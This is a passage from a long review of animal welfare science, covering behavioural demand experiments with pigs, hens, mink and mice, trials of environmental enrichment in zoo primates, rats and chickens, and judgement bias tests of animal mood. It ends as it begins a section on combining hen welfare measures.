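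In *Environmental requirements of pigs measured by behavioural demand functions*, Matthews and Ladewig (1994) had pigs press a plate with the snout in daily sessions for food, contact with another pig or simply the opening of a door. The number of presses required for each reward rose in steps from 1 to 30. Fraser and Matthews report that as the requirement rose, the pigs pressed more for food and kept their intake fairly constant, but let social contact fall. Demand for the door opening was the most elastic of the three, meaning that it fell proportionally the most as the requirement rose.

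We cannot conclude that company is a luxury for pigs, because the pigs tested could earn only brief contact through a small opening. Patterson-Kane and colleagues suspect that such barriers make many studies underestimate how much animals want company. Calves also work for social contact, especially if they can touch the other calf with their whole body.

The kind of effort required can also change how much an animal values the reward. Sows usually prefer to give birth on soil. When they had to work a door to reach a room with a soil floor, they still did so, but gave birth on concrete just as often. Patterson-Kane and colleagues suggest that the door made access to the soil seem less safe. They recommend steep or narrow passages instead, which require effort without the threat of shutting the animal out.

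Researchers have not agreed on the elasticity of demand at which a resource becomes important enough that keepers must provide it. They can compare a resource with food, which they know is valuable, and with an empty cage, which should be worth little. Many resources fall between the two, and nobody has a clear way to interpret those results.

### Whether hens suffer without a dust bath

An animal that works hard for something may not suffer without it. In *Working for a dustbath*, Widowski and Duncan (2000) had hens push a weighted door to reach peat moss. They tested each hen while she lived in a cage without litter and again while she lived in a pen with litter and a dust bath. If going without a dust bath causes suffering that builds up, hens should push harder when deprived.

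Of the ten hens that opened the door for peat, six pushed more weight when deprived, three pushed more when they had a dust bath at home, and one pushed the same in both conditions. They pushed an average of 860 grams when deprived and 682.5 grams when not, a difference that was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Widowski and Duncan concluded that hens probably work for a dust bath because they enjoy it when the chance arises, and that the results are very hard to reconcile with a model based on need and suffering.

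That conclusion seems too strong for a study of ten hens. When deprived, they pushed 26% more weight on average and were significantly more likely to dust-bathe once through the door, so deprivation apparently did increase their motivation. More strikingly, hens with a dust bath at home still pushed a heavy door to reach another, so prolonged deprivation was probably not what made them push.

### The mink and the swimming pool

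Mink on fur farms live in wire cages about 90 centimetres long and 40 wide. In the wild they patrol territories one to four kilometres long and dive for some of their prey. Defenders of the farms argue that the animals' health and breeding success show they have adapted to captivity.

In *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001) tested how hard mink would work for things that fur farms don't provide. Their manuscript, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, describes housing eight males and eight females individually, each in a farm cage connected to seven compartments. Six compartments each contained a different resource: a pool of water 20 centimetres deep, a raised platform, a box of hay to nest in, a tunnel, toys such as tennis balls, or novel objects such as traffic cones, which the researchers changed daily. The seventh was empty, to measure how hard mink would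 work for space alone.

The mink entered each compartment through a one-way door. The researchers loaded the doors with weights from nothing to 1.25 kilograms, in six steps, and kept each weight in place for a week. They then calculated the value of each compartment in four ways:

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Price elasticity | How quickly visits fall as the door gets heavier |
| Reservation price | The heaviest door the mink will push |
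| Consumer surplus | The area under the demand curve, a measure of how much the visits are worth to the mink |
| Total expenditure | All the weight the mink pushes during the experiment |

Elasticity alone can mislead. If doubling the work required for each visit makes a mink cut its visits from 40 to 20 for one compartment and from 4 to 2 for another, its elasticity is the same for both, though it does ten times as much work for the first. In *A theoretical comparison of the consumer surplus and the elasticities of demand*, Kirkden, Edwards and Broom (2003) criticise elasticity for ignoring how much work an animal has to do to keep up its consumption.

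The pool came first on all four measures, though its lead in total effort was moderate. Science News' *Consumer survey* reports that the mink pushed 17% more weight to reach it than to reach the hay, which came second.

The researchers then blocked access to one thing at a time for 24 hours and measured the stress hormone cortisol in the urine of 14 of the mink. Cortisol rose by 50% when they withheld food and by about 34% when they closed off the pool, but it did not rise when they closed off the hay or the empty compartment. Mason and colleagues concluded that caging mink on fur farms frustrates them, particularly by preventing them from swimming.

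They also described the response to losing the pool as indistinguishable from the response to losing food, but this claim is less secure. With so few animals, the lack of a significant difference would not show that the two responses were equal. The test statistic in the manuscript (t = 2.47) would also normally count as significant for a sample of this size, so there may be an error.

### Whether farmed mink miss a pool they have never had

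*To swim or not to swim* (Vinke, Hansen and colleagues, 2008), a review of the evidence on mink and water funded by two fur trade associations, raises the possibility that mink dislike finding any familiar door shut, whatever is behind it. The 2001 experiment partly answers this, since closing off the hay and the empty compartment did not raise cortisol. Mink also like to drink from a pool, and drinking less can raise cortisol, so thirst could have contributed to the rise when the pool was closed. But drinking isn't their only reason for wanting a pool, because in a separate experiment mink with water freely available in a bowl still worked to swim. Later studies of cortisol disagree. One found that it rose for two weeks after mink lost their pool and then declined, while another found no significant rise, although the mink scrabbled to get back in.

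The review's main argument is that the motivation to swim is "incentive-induced", meaning that an animal acquires it by experiencing what it comes to want. Mink that have never had a pool don't consistently show more repetitive behaviour than mink that have one, and in one study 14 of 40 mink with access to water never went in. A farmed mink might therefore not miss a pool it has never seen.

This is a serious objection to the claim that farmed mink are frustrated specifically by the lack of swimming, because every mink in the 2001 experiment had learned what the pool was like. But a mink that has never swum may still be missing a pleasure, or may be frustrated more generally by having so little to do. *The concept of behavioural needs in contemporary fur science* argues that the lack of swimming is a welfare problem, and that choosing how to study animals' needs is partly a choice about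 values.

The pool may also have affected how much the mink valued the other compartments, as Bateson warned. The pool and the toys may be what economists call substitutes, meaning that mink value each more when they don't have the other. The pool and the platform may be complements, which mink value more together. Bateson recommends looking for patterns in how animals use the resources, such as whether mink always go from the pool to the platform, and then testing the resources in different combinations.

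Steffen Hansen and Margit Jensen ran a test of this kind with mink, using a pool and a running wheel. When the mink had to work harder for one, they did not use the other more, so the two did not seem to be substitutes. As the effort required for either one rose, the mink reduced their use of it to about the same degree. A wheel may be as good an addition to a mink's cage as a pool, but it probably doesn't satisfy the desire for water.

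### Mice that paid to leave a better cage

If animals work for what improves their lives, a mouse in a well-furnished cage should have little reason to work to enter a bare one. In *The motivation of group-housed laboratory mice to leave an enriched laboratory cage*, Sherwin (2007) gave six groups of mice food, water, plenty of floor space, nesting material, a shelter, a running wheel and things to chew. One trained mouse in each group could leave for a small, empty cage by pressing a switch repeatedly.

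The mice visited the empty cage less often as the required effort rose, but they kept visiting at every level Sherwin set. The demand curve suggested that the cage was not particularly important to them. It still had some value to them, though nothing in the cage explains why.

Sherwin favours the explanation that the mice were patrolling or gathering information. A wild mouse that regularly checks its surroundings will know where to find food or shelter when it needs them, so mice may have a drive to look around that doesn't depend on liking one cage more than the other. This fits the finding in Sherwin and Nicol's *Behavioural demand functions of caged laboratory mice for additional space* (1997) that mice in standard cages also worked for extra, empty space.

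The furnished cage may also have had drawbacks that people overlook. Sherwin allows that mice may perceive their surroundings in ways we don't understand. A mouse might, for example, want a break from its cagemates. If so, its visits should be long, and mice with aggressive cagemates should make more of them, whereas a mouse that was patrolling could look around and return to its cage.

Or the mice may have valued the work itself. Many species will work for food they could get without working, a behavior called contrafreeloading. *What do animals want* argues that demand experiments tend to undervalue choice, learning and exploration, because they assume animals would rather avoid effort and because every animal in such an experiment already gets to explore and to choose, even if it chooses not to work.

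These explanations are compatible, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Each is a reason not to conclude that the empty cage was the better home. Mice also work hard to enter enriched cages. *Research Training Scholarships*, a page from the British animal welfare charity UFAW, describes mice that did so by pushing doors weighing more than three and a half times as much as they did. An animal's effort to reach a place can show that it wants to visit without showing that it wants to live there.

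### Wanting without liking

The mink researchers justified their method on the grounds that pleasure helps motivate choice. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist who studies reward, recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that until the late 1980s he and his colleagues also assumed that wanting a reward and liking it necessarily went together. Most researchers then thought dopamine produced the pleasure of a reward. Berridge's experiments on rats and food changed his mind.

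*On the physiology of jouissance* explains that researchers inferred liking from a rat's facial reactions to a taste, and wanting from how much effort the rat would make to get it. When they interfered with dopamine, the facial reactions to sugar did not change.

*Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of research on the loss of pleasure, reports that rats with more dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet rewards and work harder for food, and that blocking dopamine has the opposite effect. But changing dopamine does not reliably change how much rats seem to like the reward. Liking appears to depend on other circuits, including small areas that respond to the brain's own opioids.

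Edmund Rolls, whose work the mink researchers cited for the link between pleasure and choice, does not separate wanting and liking so sharply. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, he argues that a single specification of a reward produces both the effort to get it and the emotion on receiving it. He thinks this makes evolutionary sense because the same genes can produce both. That is a good reason to expect wanting and liking to coincide in ordinary circumstances, but a weaker reply to experiments in which researchers have changed one without the other. The facial reactions are also only an indicator, and a rat might make them without consciously feeling pleasure.

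If Berridge is right, effort is direct evidence of wanting and only indirect evidence of enjoyment. Wanting and enjoyment are most likely to differ when a drug or a barren environment has distorted what an animal wants. Rats in ordinary laboratory housing worked hard for opioids, but *What do animals want* reports that rats in complex, social housing avoided them. Rats on a very restricted diet may run in a wheel until they lose a dangerous amount of weight.

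An animal may also enjoy something it won't work for. In one experiment in the same review of lost pleasure, rodents with altered dopamine receptors were less willing to work for a reward but still showed the usual signs of liking it. So the older mice that pushed less hard to reach an enriched cage may have enjoyed it more than their effort suggested.

The sight or smell of a reward can also make an animal want it. Mink worked less for toys when they couldn't see them from where they chose, but hiding the pool seemed to make little difference to how much they wanted it. This suggests their demand for water was more than a reaction to seeing it, although the experiment involved only a few animals.

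The distinction weakens claims about enjoyment more than it weakens Dawkins's argument about suffering. A mink that scrabbles at a closed door may be frustrated even if it would not have enjoyed the swim. But a farmer could prevent that frustration either by providing a pool or by never letting the mink find out about pools. To show that providing a pool is better for the mink, we need to know whether it enjoys swimming. Patterson-Kane and colleagues recommend watching what animals do with a reward and looking for signs of good or bad feeling. In one such study, young mink with a swimming bath played more than those without.

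## Trials of environmental enrichment

Experiments in which animals work for something measure how much they want it. Keepers also need to know whether an animal is better off once it has what it wants. They try to enrich animals' lives by changing their surroundings or routine, and enrichment trials test whether these changes help. A change might be a puzzle that hides food, a climbing frame, a companion, recorded music or training sessions.

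A typical trial compares the same animals with and without enrichment. Caselli (2022) describes one with ring-tailed lemurs in a zoo, which ran from June to September 2013 under five conditions: a baseline, food-based, physical and auditory enrichment, and a period without enrichment. Observers held six half-hour sessions on each observation day and watched each lemur for two minutes per session. Over 107 hours of observation, they recorded less stress-related behaviour with enrichment.

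Comparing each animal with itself removes the effect of differences in personality and history between animals, which complicate many studies of repetitive behaviour. But something else, such as the weather or the number of visitors, may change when the enrichment is introduced. Some researchers therefore take the item away. If the behaviour then returns to its earlier level, a coincidence is less likely.

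### Two early reviews

Swaisgood and Shepherdson (2005) reviewed research on zoo animals and reported that enrichment significantly reduced stereotypic behaviour about 53% of the time. Shyne's *Meta-analytic review of the effects of enrichment on stereotypic behavior* (2006) combined 54 studies of zoo mammals and found less of the behaviour during enrichment in 57 of 63 results (90%).

The figures are compatible because the first counts only statistically significant reductions, while the second counts any reduction. Shyne's average effect was a correlation of 0.46. If every study had a true effect of this size and about 19 independent observations, roughly half would find a significant reduction and about 98% would find some reduction. The real figure of 90% is a little lower, as one would expect if enrichment works better in some places than in others.

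If enrichment did nothing, about half of the results would show less stereotypic behaviour by chance, and only two or three in a hundred would show a significant reduction. Shyne also calculated that it would take 1,726 unpublished studies with an average effect of zero to cancel the result. That makes it hard to believe that enrichment has no effect on stereotypic behaviour, but the average effect could be exaggerated if zoos mostly publish their successes.

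### A score for 248 primate trials

Duncan and Pillay's *A Metric-Based, Meta-Analytic Appraisal of Environmental Enrichment Efficacy in Captive Primates* (2025) covers more than stereotypic behaviour. They collected 172 articles that tested enrichment on 55 primate species and divided them into 248 protocols, each a kind of enrichment under particular conditions.

To compare protocols, they devised an efficacy index. Each measure in a trial scores +1 if it changed significantly in a direction that suggests better welfare, –1 if it changed significantly for the worse, and 0 if the change was unclear or not significant. The index is then

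E = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / n

where s is the score for each measure, w is its weight and n is the number of measures. Duncan and Pillay set every weight to 1, so the index runs from –1 to 1.

In their example, enrichment reduces abnormal behaviour, increases social interaction, leaves activity unchanged and increases aggression. The last column below shows the result if aggression counted three times as much as the other measures.

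| Change | Score | Equal weights | Aggression weighted 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less abnormal behaviour | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| More social interaction | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| No change in activity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| More aggression | –1 | –1 | –3 |
| Total divided by 4 | | **0.25** | **–0.25** |

The enrichment looks mildly good with equal weights and mildly bad with the others, though the animals' behaviour is the same in both cases. Duncan and Pillay accept that some changes matter more than others, and suggest that self-injury might deserve more weight than inactivity. They used equal weights because any others would have been speculative. But equal weights are also a judgement about what matters, and few keepers would accept that judgement if the aggression was causing serious wounds.

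The index also does not measure the size of a change. A small but statistically significant drop in pacing scores the same as its complete disappearance. A large drop scores 0 if the trial had too few animals for it to reach significance. The index also depends on how researchers divide up behaviour. If the researchers in the example had recorded play and grooming separately instead of as social interaction, and both had increased, the index would have been 0.4 instead of 0.25.

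Duncan and Pillay scored changes in behaviour partly by a list of criteria and partly by what the researchers in each trial considered desirable. Researchers don't always agree about what is desirable. In one of the primate trials described below, the researchers hoped that a feeding device would make the animals less active, because they took activity to be restlessness. In another, the researcher hoped that similar devices would make them more active, because she took inactivity to be boredom. The same change could therefore score +1 in one trial and –1 in the other. The criteria also count less aggression as an improvement, partly because aggression is a problem for managers and for zoos that display animals. That may be a good reason to want less aggression, but it reflects the keeper's interests as well as the animal's.

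The average score was 0.22, which doesn't mean that welfare improved by 22%. Trials would average 0.22 if 30% of measures improved and 8% got worse, or if 22% improved and none got worse.

Among the types of enrichment, training scored highest at 0.35, followed by cognitive tasks at 0.31 and feeding enrichment at 0.30. Objects such as toys scored 0.09 and sounds 0.02. The gap between feeding and toys is probably real, but the top scores are too uncertain to rank training above feeding. Animals living alone seemed to gain more than those in groups (0.30 against 0.18). But the highest score of all, 0.51, came from trials with no information on whether the animals lived alone or together, which is a reason to be cautious about differences of this size.

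About 68% of the studies concluded that enrichment had helped, and none concluded that it had done harm, even though some protocols had negative scores. Duncan and Pillay suspect publication bias, or that researchers who wanted to help their animals interpreted the results generously. They also found three case reports, which the index does not cover, of primates that had to be put down after swallowing enrichment material that blocked or perforated their intestines.

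### Using an item without benefiting from it

Trials of a new item need to measure its effect on the animals' welfare, but Duncan and Pillay found many studies that instead reported how much the animals used it.

Pipolo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Short‐Term Puzzle Feeder Enrichment Increases Food Engagement but Not Stress‐Related Behaviour*, observed six golden-headed lion tamarins, small endangered monkeys, which lived in pairs at an indoor zoo in Sweden. On five days the tamarins got their morning food in bowls. On twelve days they got the same food in transparent plastic boxes and had to reach through holes to get it out. The average time they spent on food rose from 15 minutes to 47. Three hours later, the observer watched each pair for another half hour and found no significant change in grooming or activity.

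The extra half hour doesn't show that the tamarins enjoyed the puzzle. The boxes replaced the bowls, so a hungry tamarin had no quicker way to get its breakfast. A box that is hard to empty will keep an animal busy whether or not it likes the task. Putting a bowl of the same food next to the box would have shown whether the tamarins preferred to work for it.

Pipolo and colleagues reasonably suggest that longer foraging may be good for the tamarins in itself. Wild monkeys of this family spend up to half of their active day foraging, and captive-born tamarins often survive less well after release, partly because their foraging skills are underdeveloped. Longer foraging would therefore be a gain in competence, which could be worthwhile even if the animals' mood stayed the same.

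The trial also doesn't show that the monkeys' mood stayed the same. With six animals and 17 days, it could easily have missed a modest improvement. The researchers counted walking, scratching, chasing and fighting together as activity, so less fighting could have cancelled out more exploring. They note that a monkey may groom itself because it is stressed or just to keep clean.

Animals can also respond to an item they never touch. Duncan and Pillay describe a study of zoo baboons in which a dominant animal monopolised a feeding device, and seeing this prompted other baboons to search for food. Counting only the animals that used the device would have missed this effect.

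### When novelty wears off

Suppose an animal plays with a new toy for 60 minutes on the first day, then half as long each day as the day before. A three-day trial would record an average of 35 minutes a day, but the average over a month would be 4. Studies cited by Duncan and Pillay found that chimpanzees quickly lose interest in many objects, though objects they can take apart hold their attention better.

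Some keepers therefore change the items regularly. Groneberg, Hoppe and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of regularly changing enrichment on the cognitive judgement bias*, tested whether this helps, using 21 female rats in large, well-furnished cages. Ten rats kept the same shelter, tunnel, hanging item and gnawing item throughout. For the other eleven, the researchers swapped these items twice a week, choosing from a set of twelve that the rats soon came to know.

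After about five months, the researchers used a judgement bias test to compare the two groups' moods. The rats learned that one grade of sandpaper meant a large piece of cereal in one chamber, and another grade meant a small piece in the other. When they felt a grade halfway between, the rats with changing items went to the large-piece chamber more often than the other group did. The groups did not differ significantly on two other in-between grades.

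Groneberg and colleagues think the rats whose items stayed the same had become used to them. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much the rats used the items or test their mood at the start, so they could not tell whether interest or mood declined. Rats used to change might also have been less wary of unfamiliar sandpaper, although the researchers saw no hesitation in either group. The person running the test knew which treatment each rat had received. The rats also lived in only six cages, three for each treatment, and the analysis did not account for how cagemates might affect one another's mood, so the evidence is weaker than 21 separate rats would provide.

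Earlier results were mixed. Abou-Ismail and Mendl found that rats did better with an unchanging mixture of items than with one new kind of item each week. But the mixture also gave the rats more variety at any one time, which may have mattered more than novelty. *An effective environmental enrichment framework for the continual improvement* (Taylor, Schrobback and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which rope, straw and wood on a chain did more for sows in rotation than when they were always available. Rotating familiar items is cheap and seems worth trying where animals have stopped using them. It would be a poor idea for things an animal needs every day, such as a place to hide.

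### The same device for different species

Duncan and Pillay cite a trial in which the same feeding devices reportedly reduced stereotypic behaviour in brown lemurs but increased it in Mona monkeys. An earlier account of the trial differs from theirs.

Costa (2013), in the master's thesis *Environmental Enrichment of Captive Primates*, describes the trial at Maia Zoo in Portugal with two brown lemurs, two Mona monkeys and two gibbons. Costa first gave them bamboo pieces filled with food paste, and later a wire box of fruit and straw, with periods before, between and after in which they had neither. The table shows the average number of times per minute she recorded stereotypic behaviour in each pair.

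| Phase | Sessions | Brown lemurs | Mona monkeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Bamboo | 40 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| No device | 15 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Wire box | 40 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| No device | 15 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| Final phase, no device | 40 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The Mona monkeys' stereotypic behaviour fell by more than half with each device, although the changes were not statistically significant. It rose above the baseline only after Costa removed the second device. Much of that increase may reflect how often the monkeys could be seen, because they were often out of sight during the baseline and hardly ever later. Among records in which a monkey was visible, the behaviour rose only from about 12% to 13%. Duncan and Pillay cite a later journal article on the trial, which may use a different analysis of the observations.

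The lemurs' improvement came entirely from the female, as the male never performed the behaviour. So the supposed species difference is between one lemur and two monkeys. Individuals of the same species also responded differently. The male gibbon was significantly less inactive with both devices, while the female's inactivity fell significantly only after Costa had removed them.

*The use of technology as environmental enrichment in zoos* (Hryhorenko, McWhorter and colleagues, 2025) provides somewhat broader evidence on species differences. It reviews 25 studies of devices such as touchscreens, speakers and automatic feeders. For primates, 8 of 20 outcomes were positive, compared with 6 of 7 for carnivores. But zoos gave most of the interactive devices to primates, so the devices could explain the difference. A zoo still shouldn't assume that what worked for its bears will work for its orangutans,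 or even that what worked for another zoo's gorillas will work for its own. Recordings of rainforest sounds had good effects on gorillas at one institution, mixed effects at another and no clear effect at a third.

### One barn with music and one without

Cardoso, Braz and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Music as Environmental Enrichment on Chronic Stress and Anxiety‐Related Responses*, played Bach, Mozart and Mendelssohn to 100 broiler chickens for six hours a day until the birds were 40 days old. Another 100 chickens lived in an identical barn without music. The researchers then measured the stress hormone corticosterone in the feathers of 21 birds from each barn, since feathers show how much a bird has produced over a long period. The average was 26.7 picograms per milligram with music and 36.9 without, a difference far too large to be explained by which birds they happened to sample.

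That is good evidence that the birds in the two barns differed, but not that music was the reason. One barn might have had a noisier fan, a draught or an infection that nobody noticed. Cardoso and colleagues took care to match the barns and had the same staff look after both, but they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of music from that of the barn. Testing more birds wouldn't help, because every bird that heard music would still come from the same barn. The researchers recommend using several barns or pens for each treatment, assigning treatments at random and rotating them.

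The behavioural test was inconclusive. The researchers played an alarm call and recorded how soon each bird moved, ate or called. The birds from the music barn were slower to take a step but started eating sooner, and neither difference was statistically significant.

Even if the music did lower the hormone, the chickens may not have liked it. Cardoso and colleagues suggest that it may have masked sudden noises from outside or equipment. If so, reducing the noise, for example with a quieter fan, might work as well.

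### Enrichment that helps nobody

Hanno Würbel and Joseph Garner coined the term pseudo-enrichment for items that do not improve the lives of laboratory rodents. Taylor and colleagues propose using it on farms for anything that neither improves animals' health and functioning nor gives them something they want. They argue that enrichment should be judged by its outcome, not the intention behind it. Otherwise a farm could satisfy a rule by hanging up a toy the pigs ignore, and customers would believe the pigs were living better.

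Some changes meant to improve animals' lives harm them instead. When farmers provide too little straw, sows and beef cattle may compete and fight over it. In one study, more meat chickens died after researchers added objects to their surroundings, possibly because the birds could no longer find their food and water. Straw can be genuine enrichment, but whether it helps or harms depends on how much there is and how many animals have to share it.

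Taylor and colleagues sort useful enrichment by whether it meets basic needs, gives pleasure or improves the balance of good and bad experiences over the long term. They test for pleasure by looking at what animals choose, work for and keep using. This is a reasonable first check, but an animal may want something without liking it. If the tamarins kept using their boxes only because the food was there, the test would still count the boxes as a pleasure. An item that animals ignore for months is easier to judge, unless it is there for emergencies, as a refuge from a bully might be.

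The farm's interests also influence which items animals get. Taylor and colleagues surveyed people in the Australian livestock industry, and 10 of the 14 who completed the survey ranked cost as the main obstacle to providing enrichment. The sample is tiny, but the result is not surprising. A farm may choose a cheap toy that does nothing for the animals over straw that blocks the drains.

### Taking enrichment away

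Animals often lose their enrichment when a trial ends. Latham and Mason tested whether temporary enrichment might be worse than none. They raised mice in enriched or standard cages, then moved them all to standard cages at three months. The mice from enriched cages developed far more stereotypic behaviour than those that had lived in standard cages from birth.

The mice that had lost their enrichment also worked harder to get it back. Only in this group was how hard a mouse worked linked to its corticosterone level after the move. Among males from enriched cages, the hormone response to the move also predicted stereotypic behaviour 30 days later. Latham and Mason suggest that frustration at the loss was part of the cause, but say all these results need replicating. Deer mice and mink raised in good housing showed the opposite pattern. Pigs showed a hint of the same frustration, taking longer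 to approach an ambiguous cue after researchers returned them from enriched pens to barren ones.

None of this shows that the mice would have been better off without their first three months. A mouse that lives well for three months and badly for one may have a better life overall than a mouse that lives fairly badly for all four. But the comparison is less favourable for an animal that gets two weeks of enrichment in a trial and then spends years without it. So a keeper who couldn't continue an enrichment that worked should hesitate before starting it.

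Frustration also makes trials harder to interpret. Suppose a monkey paces for 20 minutes a day before it gets a toy, 20 minutes while it has the toy and 30 minutes after losing it. A researcher who compared only the last two periods would conclude that the toy reduced pacing by ten minutes, though the monkey never paced less than it did at the start. Duncan and Pillay scored removal studies this way, counting the harm from losing enrichment as a benefit of having it. That may be right in some cases, but in others the harm may come from the loss itself.

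### What a sound trial needs

Suppose a group of zoos wants to know whether puzzle feeders are good for tamarins. They could introduce the feeders to a dozen enclosures at different times, in random order. If behaviour improves in each enclosure soon after its feeder arrives, and not in those that don't have one yet, the weather or the season is an unlikely explanation. The zoos don't have to remove any feeders to show this. Because each feeder goes to a whole enclosure, the analysis should treat the enclosure as the unit, however many tamarins live in it.

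Keepers should spend as much time with the animals in enclosures still waiting for a puzzle as with those whose puzzles they have to fill. Otherwise the tamarins with puzzles might be responding to the keepers' extra company. Duncan and Pillay raise a similar doubt about training, which may help primates because they learn something, because it occupies them or because they spend time with a person.

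Before the trial, the researchers should write down which changes would count as better, which as worse and how much each matters. They should record use of the feeder separately from its effects, and look for those effects at times of day when the tamarins aren't using it. Most studies measure only behaviour. Of the 248 primate protocols, just 16 used more than one kind of assessment, and only one of the 25 studies of technology included a physiological measure. Measures of health, hormones or mood would help, especially if they can fail in different ways. People who don't know which enclosures have feeders should score the recordings wherever possible.

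The trial should run long enough to show whether the animals lose interest, which means months for a permanent feature. The report should give results for each animal as well as the average, since a feeder that one tamarin enjoys may let it keep food from its partner. It should also include the measures that did not change or got worse.

Duncan and Pillay point out that few institutions have the staff or money to test enrichment rigorously, and most just make it part of the daily routine. A single zoo can still record what it tried and what happened, and pool its records with those of other zoos. To find out whether a type of enrichment works in general, it is usually more useful to study more enclosures than to watch the same few for longer.

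## When measures disagree and keepers must give a verdict

In a trial that records tamarins' health, hormones and mood as well as their behaviour, some of these may improve while others stay the same or get worse. The keeper still has to decide whether to keep using the feeder. Farm inspectors have a harder decision, because they may have to pass or fail a whole farm on dozens of measures. Researchers at the University of Bristol ran a series of experiments on how well such measures agree in hens. The latest included the judgement bias test, a mood test that Bristol researchers had devised for rats.

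### How a judgement bias test works

Anxious and depressed people tend to interpret ambiguous events unfavourably. In 2004 Emma Harding, Elizabeth Paul and Michael Mendl looked for the same tendency in rats:

1. They taught rats to press a lever when they heard a certain tone, which brought food.
2. They taught the same rats not to press when they heard a tone of a different pitch, so as to avoid 30 seconds of unpleasant noise.
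3. They moved some of the rats to unpredictable housing, where the cage might be tilted one day and the bedding damp another. The other rats' housing stayed the same.
4. After nine days they began playing tones of intermediate pitch, which brought neither food nor noise, and recorded whether and how quickly each rat pressed.

Rats in unpredictable housing were slower than the comparison group to press when they heard the food tone or the ambiguous tones closest to it. They also tended to press less often, though that difference was not statistically significant. The two groups did not differ significantly in how fast they ate or how active they were, so differences in hunger or activity are unlikely explanations. Mendl still cautioned, in the University of Bristol's *Rats may be pessimistic too*, that nobody can know for certain what emotions other animals experience.

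Researchers call a response optimistic if the animal acts as though the reward is coming, and pessimistic if it acts as though the punishment is. These words describe behaviour, and mood is only one possible cause. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* (2023) proposes another, a shift in the curve that shows how an animal's response changes as a cue moves gradually from one trained tone to the other. If an experience can shift that curve by changing how the animal learns or generalises, responses to the middle tones could change while mood stays the same.

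### The test's record so far

*Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals* (Lagisz, Zidar and colleagues, 2020) combined 71 studies of 22 species, from bees to monkeys. Each study compared animals in relatively good conditions with animals in worse ones. Those in better conditions were more optimistic on average, but only by a fifth of a standard deviation. If one animal were picked at random from each group, the one from the better conditions would be more optimistic about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if conditions made no difference.

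The average effect was somewhat larger for the middle cue (0.25) and for the cue next to the punished one (0.30). The average reached 0.6 when the researchers used only the cue in each comparison that had the largest effect in the expected direction. But selecting results by their direction would produce a positive average even if conditions had no effect on mood.

Results varied much more between studies than chance would explain, and differences in species, sex and procedure accounted for little of this variation. Only 113 of the 459 results came from trials that reported keeping the tester unaware of the treatment. However, Lagisz and colleagues found no sign of publication bias, and drugs that should alter mood tend to shift judgement bias in the expected direction.

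Lagisz and colleagues, whose team included Mendl and Paul, two of the judgement bias test's inventors, conclude that the test is valid. The evidence suggests that average scores across many animals reflect something about their conditions, but the effect is too small for a keeper to learn much from one animal's score. Even experiments usually have too few animals. Lagisz and colleagues recommend at least 50 per group to reliably detect an effect size of 0.4, but the standard formula gives about 100 per group if the two groups consist of different animals.

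Gazzano, Ciurli and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks*. They reviewed 32 studies of dogs, 28 of which used the same kind of task. A dog learns that one place has food and another has none, and researchers time its approach to places in between. Some treatments made dogs more optimistic, including games in which they search by smell. But the same dog's results often changed from one test to the next and agreed only partly with other measures of welfare.

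In one of these studies, which tested 16 laboratory Labradors, the dogs' ability to learn locations accounted for 56% of the variation in how quickly they approached. A dog that hesitates in this test may therefore be confused about where the food is rather than gloomy.

### What hens choose and what their bodies show

If hens choose what is good for them, their welfare indicators should look better in the surroundings they prefer. Nicol and colleagues tested this with 60 hens in a 2009 paper. They used three kinds of pen: one with a wire floor, one with wood shavings, and one with peat, shavings, perches and a nest box. Each hen lived in each kind twice, for 35 days at a time. The researchers recorded over 100 responses from every hen and compared them with her choices.

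Hens in pens they preferred had lower body temperatures and less glucose in their blood, digested their food better and groomed themselves more. They also reacted less to new objects and had a lower ratio between two types of white blood cell, a ratio that rises with stress. The analysis controlled for the type of pen, so these differences were associated with living in a preferred pen and not just with a particular feature, such as litter.

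Many other indicators that researchers had believed to be valid showed no link with the hens' choices. That counts against them but does not show that they are worthless, because an experiment that uses choice to check other indicators has the weaknesses of preference tests. A hen may not notice, for example, that one pen is weakening her bones, and a measure of bone strength would then provide information that her choice did not.

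Nicol, Caplen and colleagues (2011), in *Relationships between multiple welfare indicators measured in individual chickens*, used the data from the same 60 hens to find out whether the indicators agreed. Because this was a new analysis of the first experiment's data, it can't confirm that experiment's results.

The researchers first calculated how much each indicator varied between hens and how much it varied in the same hen from one 35-day phase to the next. About 69% of the variation in whether a hen's comb stood upright was between hens, so comb posture reflected differences between hens more than the effects of their housing. About 96% of the variation in how quickly hens approached a new object was within the same hen, so this measure could be sensitive to a hen's present conditions. It could also reflect her age or the object itself, since the researchers used a different object in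 each phase.

In the approach test, hens that were more watchful or slower to approach a strange object tended to have lower levels of several signs of stress. Hens were also slower to approach in pens they preferred. Both findings contradict the usual assumption that a hen that hangs back is frightened and therefore doing badly. The correlations with stress were modest, mostly between 0.24 and 0.35, so each sign of stress accounted for at most about an eighth of the variation in how hens responded. Still, a breeder who selects bold hens in the hope of getting calmer ones might be selecting for the wrong trait.

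Comfort behaviour, such as preening and stretching, did not correlate strongly with the signs of stress, though earlier work had linked it to what hens choose. Resting levels of the stress hormone corticosterone, the most common physiological measure in welfare studies, did not match the hens' choices at all.

Nicol and colleagues also explain why researchers should take all the measures from the same animals. In an earlier study, hens in less crowded aviaries died more often and had worse feathers than hens in more crowded ones, but their livers showed fewer signs of stress. Both findings could be true if some hens thrived while pecking others to death. A flock average would describe neither the hens that pecked nor their victims.

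### An attempt to locate welfare from several directions

In *Assessing Animal Welfare*, Paul, Browne and colleagues (2022) tried to judge the welfare of 60 more hens by looking for where different measures agreed, much as a lost walker finds her position by seeing where compass bearings on three landmarks cross on a map. They used preference, judgement bias and a long list of physical and behavioural measures.

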